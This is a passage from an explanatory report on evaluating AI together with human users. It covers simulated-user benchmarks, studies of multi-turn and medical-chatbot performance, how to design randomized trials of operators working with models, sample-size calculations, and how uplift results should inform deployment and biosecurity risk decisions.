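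However, the version without a user also gave the agent a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as solving it. With a user, the agent had to find out what was wrong by asking. The 18- and 25-point differences therefore combine the difficulty of understanding the user and of getting the user to do the right thing. Giving the agent the ticket while leaving the phone with the user would separate the two.

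In a third version, the agent received the full list of correct steps but still had to talk the user through their part. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, so some of their failures there came from not knowing the solution. Long tasks were hard with or without a user. With a user, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, and the advantage of working without one shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20.

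The simulated user's role also affected the scores. Agents did better with a user described as fairly comfortable with phones than with the retired librarian. When the prompt contained no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the role is not a neutral choice.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Reviewers found customer errors in 40% of the retail conversations they read, and in 12% of the conversations the error made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one retail task in eight. The rates were lower in the telephone tasks, at 16% and 6%, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the simulated phone limiting what the user can do. Each pair of figures comes from only 50 conversations.

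A simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave nothing like a person. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from agents, but only on how well they follow their instructions, not on realism. In one example, the simulated user gives a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the information-gathering the task was meant to test. The most common failure it found has almost no visible effect on the agent's score, so developers who look only at that score would miss it.

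### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting benchmark questions across several messages. In one original question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

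GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The drop appeared in every model, and even in conversations of only two turns. (The paper also gives relative drops of 35% and 39%. A fall from 90 to 65 is 28%, so those figures presumably average the drops for separate models or tasks.)

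Laban and colleagues distinguish a model's aptitude (its score in its best runs) from its unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). Aptitude fell slightly, while unreliability rose sharply. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a complete solution too early, and then keep it when new information contradicted it.

The researchers think the drop is probably larger with real users, because their simulated user always supplied everything in the end and rarely wandered off the subject. But the simulation may also have exaggerated the drop, because a person can answer three questions in one message, while the simulated user never revealed more than one piece of information at a time, however well the model asked. The scoring may have reduced the drop, since the models had several chances and a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right. The experiment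 is good evidence of a weakness in the models, but the 25-point drop is not an estimate of what real users lose.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the model misreads what the user wants. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop across a range of models. If they are right, the models can do the tasks, and developers could recover much of the loss without training a more capable model. The strongest models in the original experiment, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller today.

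### Simulated patients against real participants

None of these experiments shows whether simulated users behave like real ones. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating the Oxford trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It consulted one of the trial's three models about a scenario, then answered the same two questions as the participants. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

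| Average across the three models | Model alone | Simulated patient with model | Real participant with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chooses the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients did no worse than the models alone at choosing a course of action, whereas the real participants did worse. At identifying conditions, the simulated patients scored 34 points below the models alone, a little over half the drop seen with real participants. A developer relying on the simulation would have noticed a problem in the conversations but thought the product much safer than it was.

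The simulation also did poorly at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting the real participants' score in each scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide (up to 0.51 either way), so a moderate relationship is still possible, but a slope near 1 is not.

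Part of the problem is that the simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario varied. Another likely problem is that telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. It may still have influenced which symptoms the simulated patient mentioned and which suggestions it accepted, the two steps where real participants' performance suffered most.

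### A simulator trained on real conversations

A simulator might do better if it learned from people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected data to test this, using 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Half of them could consult the chatbot immediately, and the others had to try each question themselves first. All participants earned a small bonus for each right answer.

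The researchers also gave each question to the models alone, 50 times. Models' free answers predicted what people would achieve with them much better than the usual method of making a model reply with a single letter. Scores from free answers differed from users' results by 10 points on average, compared with 21 points for single-letter answers.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
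|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

(The models answered freely, and the people could use the chatbot immediately.)

In mathematics and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama roughly matched Llama alone. On the moral scenarios, people using Llama did much better than Llama alone, but people without a chatbot scored 79%, so Llama did not help them. Across all five subjects, the average gap between the two models was 25 points when they were tested alone and 9 when people used them. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would greatly overestimate the benefit of the better model.

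To find out why GPT-4o's lead shrank, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had always got right. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of them. In most of the conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and it often left out something essential. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to imitate people who have a question in mind rather than on a screen. That is reasonable, but someone with the text in front of them would probably leave out less.

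The researchers then trained GPT-4o as a simulated user on the conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Before training, its question-by-question results correlated at 0.41 with those of real people using GPT-4o and at 0.39 with those of people using Llama. Training raised these correlations to 0.63 and 0.65. The average error fell from 19 points to 15 for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for Llama. The untrained simulator's main fault was that it succeeded too often, since it rarely reproduced human mistakes.

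These gains look smaller when compared with a simpler method, which is to score the models' own free answers with no user involved. Those scores had correlations of 0.49 and 0.61 with the human results, which made them better predictors than the untrained simulator and, for Llama, only slightly worse than the trained one. Both simulators did beat the usual single-letter scores, which had correlations of only 0.30 and 0.21. The test used new questions but the same two chatbots, so it doesn't show that the simulator would predict how well people do with a new model, which is the main reason for wanting a simulator.

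### Customers who are too easy to serve

Two studies from 2026 ran τ-bench with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

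The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to put their name, email address and order number in the first message, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulators politely tried another approach.

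More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated customers. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. When they prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human users, some of its habits became more human, but the agent's success rates moved further from those it had with people.

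A simulated user can predict human results fairly well without sounding human. GPT-4o's style was among the least human of the general-purpose simulators, yet the agent's success rates with it were among the closest to those with people. Across difficulty levels, the success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by about 10 points on average, compared with about 8 points between one group of people and another.

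In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an accurate average can hide large errors at individual levels of difficulty. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels, ranging from tasks the agent (GPT-4o) had always failed with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. This choice set the simulated average at 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, about five points lower, but at a typical level of difficulty the two success rates differed by 15 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

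The first of these differences is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. Each level is based on five runs, and tasks that failed all five will tend to do somewhat better when repeated, even with the same simulator. This selection effect doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39%. The average for all retail tasks was 67.8%, so repeating the 60% tasks should, if anything, have raised their score.

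The results also depended on who the users were. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated customer can match both groups. The simulated results were much further from the second group's. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score by up to nine points.

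Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to find the cause of each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49% and the user alone in 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's execution errors and largely miss what happens when a customer misunderstands something or does only part of what they should.

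Replacing the customer leaves open who should judge the outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered 70.6% of the conversations successful among those that τ-bench had scored as failures. Some of these may be valid solutions that the automatic check rejects, but a customer can also be satisfied with an agent that has broken the company's policy, so the human verdict isn't necessarily right. Using a model as the judge introduced other errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and its answers indicated more willingness to use the agent again.

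### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are useful for catching faults in an agent before people use it. If an agent fails with a simulated customer who is polite and supplies every detail, and a check of the transcript shows that the simulator didn't cause the failure, the agent will probably fail with a difficult customer too. Success with a simulated customer is much weaker evidence of how the agent will do with real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing with simulators on the full set of tasks and with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the conclusions agree.

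The human results can also correct the simulated ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how well people do with a model across a large pool of questions, but can afford to test people on only 100 of them. The simulator can answer the whole pool, which shows whether those 100 were unusually easy or hard. If simulated and human scores have a correlation of r from question to question, the corrected estimate is about as precise as testing people on

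100 / (1 − r²)

questions without a simulator. With the correlations from ChatBench, this gives:

| Used to correct results from 100 questions | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained simulator | 120 | 118 |
| Model-alone score (free answers) | 132 | 159 |
| Trained simulator | 166 | 173 |

(Calculated from the published correlations, assuming that they hold across the whole pool.)

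A trained simulator could therefore save a developer some, but not most, of the cost of a human trial. If the correlation is zero, as the Oxford results for medical conditions suggest, the simulator would leave the effective sample size at 100 questions.

Developers probably use simulated users most often to compare agents, and this use has had little testing. Both τ-bench studies gave people only one agent, so neither shows whether an agent that does better than another with simulated customers also does better with real ones. The ranking could change if one agent is better at asking questions and the other at carrying out a complete request, because skill at asking questions doesn't improve an agent's score when the simulator volunteers everything. The same bias could affect training, since *UserProxyBench* notes that some developers now train agents on conversations with simulated users.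 Such training would give an agent little incentive to learn to ask for what a real customer leaves out.

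## How should a trial of operator and model together be designed?

A simulator can reduce the number of people an evaluation needs, but measuring delivered capability still requires a trial with real operators. In interviews led from the research organisation RAND in July and August 2025, 16 practitioners told Paskov and colleagues what tends to go wrong in such trials. The trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect trials run by universities and independent research institutes.

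### The decision and the quantity to estimate

Trials of the same model need different participants, comparison groups and outcomes depending on the question they are meant to answer. A hospital considering a chatbot wants to know what its own doctors would gain from it, given the tools they already have. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know what a determined beginner could do with a model that a company is about to release.

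One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that safety trials often confuse how well people use a model today with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A trial with untrained participants measures the first. To estimate the second, researchers have to train participants or recruit experienced users, and even then they are partly guessing.

The decision also determines how large a benefit must be to matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recommends fixing that threshold before the analysis. A researcher who sets it afterwards can describe almost any result as important or negligible.

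Statisticians call the exact quantity that a trial is meant to estimate its estimand. In these trials it is usually the effect of having access to a model, whether or not people use it. The effect of using the model is a different estimand. If access changes results only by changing whether people use the model, then

effect of use = effect of access / (share who use it with access − share who use it without)

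Suppose access raises the success rate by 6 percentage points, 80% of the people with access use the model, and 20% of the control group find a way to use it too. The effect of use is 6 / (0.8 − 0.2), or 10 points, among the people whose use depended on access. The effect of access is more relevant to the hospital, because its doctors will also be free to ignore the chatbot. The effect of use is probably more relevant to the government, because a determined attacker would use the model.

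### Operators and tasks

The participants should resemble the people the decision concerns, but often they can't. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they rely on students or professionals with quite different motives. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Most of the trials described in the interviews found participants through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach, so even a careful result may apply to a narrower group than its headline suggests.

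Participants also differ in their skill with AI. If they are all beginners, the result may not apply to experienced users. If one group in a small trial happens to contain more experienced users than the other, that imbalance will cause some of the difference between the groups. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, balance the groups on it and give everyone introductory training.

Trial designers should also decide whether to tell participants how well they did. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined earlier studies and found that explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. But if operators would get feedback at work, a trial that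 withholds it may well understate what they could achieve.

The choice of tasks can change the answer even more. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, distinguishes "old tasks", which fill a typical day before AI is available, from "new tasks", which fill a typical day afterwards. It expects this ordering, because people shift their time towards the work that AI speeds up:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

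A trial that draws its tasks from a company's 2021 records will tend to understate how much more valuable people's work has become, and one that uses this month's tasks will tend to overstate it. Including both kinds of task and reporting their results separately would give a range.

In misuse studies, participants can attempt only a few of the many routes an attacker might take. A practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Experts can at least say before the trial how well the chosen route represents the rest, which makes it harder to reinterpret the route's importance once the results are known.

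### Three arms on the same tasks

A trial should ideally have three arms, or conditions to compare: the model alone, the operator alone and the two together. If any one is missing, the trial lacks information that a decision is likely to need.

| Arms in the trial | What they show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, joint | Uplift (J − H) | Whether the model had more to offer |
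| Model alone, joint | Shortfall (A − J) | Whether the operator gained anything |
| Model alone, operator alone | Which is better (A − H) | Anything about the pair |
| All three | Uplift, shortfall and synergy | |

If a trial without a model-alone arm finds no uplift for a group of technicians, their employer can't tell whether to wait for a better model or to change the software and training.

Leaving out the operator-alone arm is just as limiting, because the trial then can't show whether the model helps the operator. If the model alone scores 80% and the pair scores 70%, the pair falls 10 points short of the model. But technicians who score 50% without the model gain 20 points from using it, while technicians who score 75% without it lose 5.

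All three arms need the same tasks, because otherwise a difference between two arms may only reflect a difference in task difficulty. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026 had no arm in which the AI worked alone.

Brodeur and colleagues came close to the full design. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team worked without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or in an "AI-led" arm where ChatGPT did the work with minimal human involvement. Because the AI-led arm still included a team, its score lies between A and J. Measuring A would have required running the model on the same papers without a team.

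The model-alone arm needs no participants, so researchers can run it many times per task. Choosing what to give the model is the difficult part. A complete, well-written task shows what the model can do in ideal conditions. Researchers can also take each operator's first message from the joint arm and give it to a fresh copy of the model. If the model scores 90% with the complete task and 65% with the operators' first messages, those messages account for about 25 percentage points of potential loss. The rest of the conversation can recover some of that loss or add to it.

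Some tasks don't allow a model-alone arm; a language model can't pipette, for example. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that comparing a pair with its members working alone excludes tasks that neither could attempt alone. The nearest substitute for a model-alone arm would be an experienced technician who follows the model's instructions exactly and corrects nothing. This would show how good the advice is when the person carrying it out has the necessary manual skill.

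The operator-alone arm is harder to define than it used to be. Some control groups have only a search engine, while others have human experts or other software. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, so uplift is always relative to some earlier tool.

People also get used to AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that an engineer working without AI now would be significantly slower than an engineer was before language models existed. If so, an operator-alone arm in 2026 measures how people would perform if they lost access tomorrow, and comparing against it gives a larger uplift than comparing against how people worked in 2021. Both uplifts are reasonable to measure, but they can differ greatly.

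### Randomizing people, teams or tasks

Randomizing tasks instead of people, as Becker and colleagues did in METR's 2025 trial, needs fewer participants and suits short, separate tasks. If people learn something from the model during one task and use it in a later task without AI, the measured uplift shrinks.

For a project lasting weeks, or one that teaches a skill, randomizing people is safer. Even then, participants in the same laboratory or office may pass the model's advice to one another. Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of randomization to fit how people influence one another, which can mean assigning whole teams, classes or clinics. Assigning whole groups requires a larger trial, because ten people on one team provide less information than ten people who never meet.

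Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, but the practitioners described several problems it doesn't solve. The remedies in the table come from Paskov and colleagues' interviews, while the last column is an assessment of how fully each remedy solves its problem.

| Threat | Remedy | How complete is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tools that people ordinarily use keep changing | Specify exactly what the control group has, using a standard set where one exists | Partial: ordinary tools may have changed again by the time anyone uses the result |
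| Participants differ in skill with AI | Measure it, balance the groups on it and provide training | Partial: a few hours of training can't replace months of practice |
| The model changes during the study | Get access to a fixed version, including its settings and safety filters | Nearly complete, if the provider cooperates |
| Control participants use AI | Block and monitor it, keep the groups apart and reward compliance | Partial: people have other devices |
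| Participants expect AI to help | Keep the graders and analysts from knowing who had AI | Partial: the participants still know |

Paskov and colleagues rated changes to the model as the problem most specific to language models, since a drug's formula doesn't change during a trial. One practitioner noticed during planning that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. If a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison becomes less reliable. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a model whose weights they can download and run themselves, though it may not be the one they want to test.

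To prevent or detect AI use in the control group, the practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some also suggested removing offenders from the data, but the people who cheat are probably not typical. They may be the ones who were struggling most, so removing them could make the control group look better than it should. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate the effect of using AI.

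Blocking software helps keep participants from using AI, but some still get around it. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States were paid to give up AI assistants, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded violations. Among those in the 14-day group who finished the study, 81% complied. A fifth of all participants dropped out, and more of them left the one-day group than the 14-day group. A ban on AI should be easier to enforce during a single supervised afternoon, but the design of a trial that lasts weeks has to allow for both cheating and dropouts.

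Whether participants' expectations bias a trial depends partly on what the trial is meant to measure. People who trust AI may try harder with it, or check it less. This distorts an estimate of the model's own contribution, but for a hospital it is part of the effect of giving doctors access, because its doctors will have expectations too.

### What to score and what to record

The main outcome should be the result of the whole task, such as a working program, a correct diagnosis or a completed laboratory procedure. The Active Site trial showed that a group can be ahead at most steps and still finish no more often. But when few people finish, this outcome doesn't show where the others failed, so researchers should also record what the operator asked at each step, what the model answered, what the operator did with the answer, and whether the step worked.

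Those records let analysts distinguish bad advice from good advice that nobody followed. A chat log alone isn't enough because it shows only what the model recommended. At Active Site, only the lab notebooks showed what participants did.

The choice of outcome can change a trial's main finding. In an experiment with four work tasks, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people with AI scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute, but the time they took was not significantly different. If points per minute were average points divided by average time, the first two figures would imply that people with AI took 22% less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). But if it were an average of each person's own rate, a few people who finished very quickly could have raised it. The same experiment could be summarised as "61% more productive", "25% better" or "no faster", so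 researchers should name the main outcome before they see any data.

The outcome also has to measure the ability in question. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without making the work better. Not telling graders which group produced the work gives some protection, but a detailed rubric or a physical measurement is better, because graders may recognize a model's style.

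### A trial with two models and no control group

Developers refused to work without AI, which undermined METR's repeat trial, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR piloted such a design and published the results on 30 November 2026, in a note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud.

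All the participants had the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. The people with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 / 4.4).

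Because everyone gets the same task, participants can't hold back the work that AI would speed up most, and a longer program earns no extra credit. Researchers could hide the model's name by putting both models in the same harness, though regular users might still recognize a model by its style. Hiding the name this way is impossible when one group has no AI.

The 1.8 is the speed-up in reaching one result on one task. If everyone found the same easy improvements in the first half hour, the speed-up in reaching that earlier result would be close to 1. For a harder target that people with Opus 4.6 never reached, the speed-up couldn't be calculated. The 1.8 is based on active human time, so it doesn't measure how much the two models differed in elapsed time or computing cost.

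One would also expect current models to do well at making a script faster, since they can run the script, see the new time and try again, whereas much research offers no such feedback. METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts, and the pilot was mainly a test of the method. The 1.8 is an encouraging sign that the design can detect a difference between models, but it would be a mistake to use it as the speed-up for AI research in general.

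Even a large version of this trial couldn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it. Suppose people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If people with Opus 4.6 took 20% longer than they would have without AI, they would be working at 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 times their unaided speed, and people with Fable 5 would be working at 0.83 × 1.8 = 1.5 times theirs. The trial would have the same result if Opus 4.6 doubled people's unaided speed and Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast.

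In principle, a series of trials could solve this. If one trial compares no AI with an old model and the next compares the old model with a new one, multiplying the two ratios gives the new model's effect relative to no AI. But this works only if the people and tasks are much the same in each trial. Multiplying METR's 1.8 by the slowdown it measured in 2025 would combine results from a research script and large open-source projects, and from different models. A fixed task also becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually the newest model will finish it almost at once.

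Comparing two joint scores doesn't measure shortfall either. Adding runs of each model without a person would reveal it with little extra work, because a computer can measure the running time. These runs would also show whether the person was still contributing anything.

### How many people does the trial need?

At Active Site, 6.6% of the people without models completed the core sequence. Suppose that a repeat should be able to detect a rise to 15%. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no real effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if there is one, which statisticians call 80% power. The approximate number of people per arm is

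n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The bracket measures how much chance variation to expect. For this example it is 0.0616 + 0.1275, or about 0.189, and the squared difference is 0.084², or 0.0071. The result is about 210 people per arm, or 420 in total.

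The required sample size rises quickly as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which requires a still larger sample.

| Success rate with the model (6.6% without) | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
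|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,030 | 1,750 |
| 15% | 210 | 360 |
| 27% | 50 | 80 |

(Calculated with the formula and rounded. It is less accurate when very few people succeed.)

The last row uses the completion rate that forecasters expected of people with models at Active Site. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants, or 55 per arm if split equally in two. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial of that size has 80% power only if the model raises the rate to about 25%. Many of these trials measured outcomes that are easier to detect than a rare success, so they weren't necessarily too small. But for rare, end-to-end outcomes, a finding of no significant effect in a trial of 110 people is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

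With 210 people per arm, the chance of detecting the rise to 15% falls from 80% to about 50% when the significance level moves from 5% to 0.5%. The stricter level may still be a good choice when the danger is exaggerating a product's benefits, but it is a poor one when the trial tests whether a model helps with weapons, where missing a real effect is usually the more serious error. Kelly and colleagues advise treating the P value as a matter of degree and always reporting the interval, which matters more than the exact cut-off. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines produces better studies.

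Several ordinary complications call for a larger trial:

- **Teams.** If teams of five are the unit of randomization, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike teammates' results are. With a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so each arm needs about 294 people, or 59 teams.
- **Control participants who use AI.** If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits fully, its success rate rises from 6.6% to 8.3%. The difference to detect shrinks, and each arm needs about 350 people.
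- **Subgroups.** Suppose researchers want to know whether experienced AI users gain more than beginners, with half the sample in each category. Detecting a gap between the two gains as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.
- **Optimism.** Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which repeat studies typically found less than half the original effect. A team that bases its plans on an earlier trial's 8.4-point rise, and expects half of it, needs about 700 people per arm.

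Few organisations can afford to recruit hundreds of novices for eight weeks of laboratory work. A cheaper option is to have each person do several shorter tasks under both conditions, which cancels out differences between people but gives up the single long project. One practitioner pointed out that companies often introduce new tools in phases anyway, so they could also run an experiment by choosing at random who gets a tool first.

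Whatever the trial's size, researchers should publish their main outcome measure and analysis plan before collecting data, then report all departures from the plan. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who never opened the chatbot.

### Separating the operator's skill from the model's contribution

A trial's average uplift depends on who took part. To predict what another group would gain, or what the same group would gain from another model, researchers need to know how much of the result came from the people and how much from the model. Item response theory, a method developed for scoring exams, can help. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so people who answered different questions can still be compared.

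In the simplest account, a person's chance of success depends on their skill, the task's difficulty and the model, if they use one.

log-odds of success alone = θ − b

log-odds of success with the model = κ + m − b

Here θ is the person's solo skill, κ is their skill at working with AI, b is the difficulty of the task and m is the model's contribution. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zero means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%.)

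Take two invented people, a task of difficulty 0 and a model that contributes 1.5.

| | Solo skill θ | Skill with AI κ | Success alone | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | −0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Ben | −1.0 | 0.5 | 27% | 88% |

Ana gains nothing from the model, while Ben gains 61 points and overtakes her. A trial would therefore show no benefit from the model if all the participants were like Ana, and an enormous one if they were all like Ben. If a new model contributes 2.5 instead of 1.5, Ana's success rate should rise to 88% and Ben's to 95%.

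That prediction assumes that κ stays the same from one model to the next, which researchers can check by having some people use both models. The data also can't determine the levels of κ and m separately, because adding 1 to everyone's κ and subtracting 1 from m would leave every prediction unchanged. The usual solution is to set the average κ to zero. The m of 1.5 is then what an operator of average skill gets from the model. It doesn't directly measure how well the model would do alone, which still requires model-alone runs on the same tasks.

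Riedl and Weidmann applied this approach in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, they found that solo skill and skill with AI were statistically distinct. This finding is supported by a difference of 50.9 on a measure of how well a statistical model predicts new data. The difference is about five times its standard error of 10.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

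People who got more out of the AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to get more out of it on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.96). This suggests that skill with AI is more than knowing when to let the model answer. If it were only that, people who did well on the first kind of question would have no particular advantage on the second.

Riedl and Weidmann also measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends. It predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. For someone with a score of zero, the estimated benefit of access to AI was −0.07. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* treats this as no benefit, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are also consistent with a considerable gain or loss. The link between theory of mind and performance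 with AI is plausible, since an operator who can imagine what information the model lacks is more likely to supply it, and operators in the Oxford trial often left out such details.

Professional expertise is a poor guide to skill with AI. Two groups of doctors with identical exam results could differ in how much they get from a chatbot. A short set of practice tasks before the trial, some done alone and some with a model, would give a rough estimate of each participant's skill at working both ways. Researchers could use those estimates to balance the groups and to adjust the final result to reflect the people the decision concerns.

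A trial can separate a person's skill at the work from their skill at using the model only if each person does several tasks with the model and several without it. In Active Site's trial, each participant had models throughout or not at all, so nobody can tell whether a person who succeeded with a model was good at laboratory work or good at using the model.

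## How should a delivered result be used in decisions about deployment and risk?

Suppose a model alone gets 90% of a set of biology questions right (the model-alone score, A), people without it get 50%, and typical people with it get 60% (the joint score, J). A college buying the model for its students should expect ten more right answers per hundred, not the forty that A implies. For someone judging whether the model could help an attacker, J measured with average novices may understate the danger, because a more skilled or more patient user might gain the other 30 points.

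Buyers and risk assessors also have reason to look at opposite ends of the same interval. At Active Site, access to models changed the completion rate by between −9.9 and 6.9 percentage points. A company hoping to staff a laboratory with beginners shouldn't plan on any benefit, because it loses money if it expects too much of the model. A government misses a threat if it expects too little, and it can't rule out a rise of 6.9 points, which would about double the internet group's rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%.

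Averages matter less to the government as well. A hospital treats every patient, so it needs to know how well its doctors do on average, but an attack needs only one success. If ten people work separately and each has a 5.2% chance of finishing, the completion rate with models at Active Site, the chance that at least one finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.052)¹⁰ = 41%

At the internet group's 6.6% success rate, it is 49%. Finishing at Active Site meant succeeding at separate tasks with a harmless virus, which is far from making a weapon. But a low individual success rate is less reassuring when many people might try.

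### Is a result with novices a lower bound?

Novices' results are a lower bound on what the best operator could achieve with the same model, provided that the trial didn't make the work easier than it would be for an attacker. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti notes that the Active Site result also depended on the participants' skill with the models. For example, 40% of them never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of a failed experiment. He doesn't know whether uploading more images would have helped. He adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial conducted soon after release won't measure those tools' effect.

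Other features of the trial may have made the work easier. The models ran without safety filters, the laboratory was already equipped, and nobody had to obtain dangerous materials or hide what they were doing. Righetti says it is still unclear whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects, but he thinks this one suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

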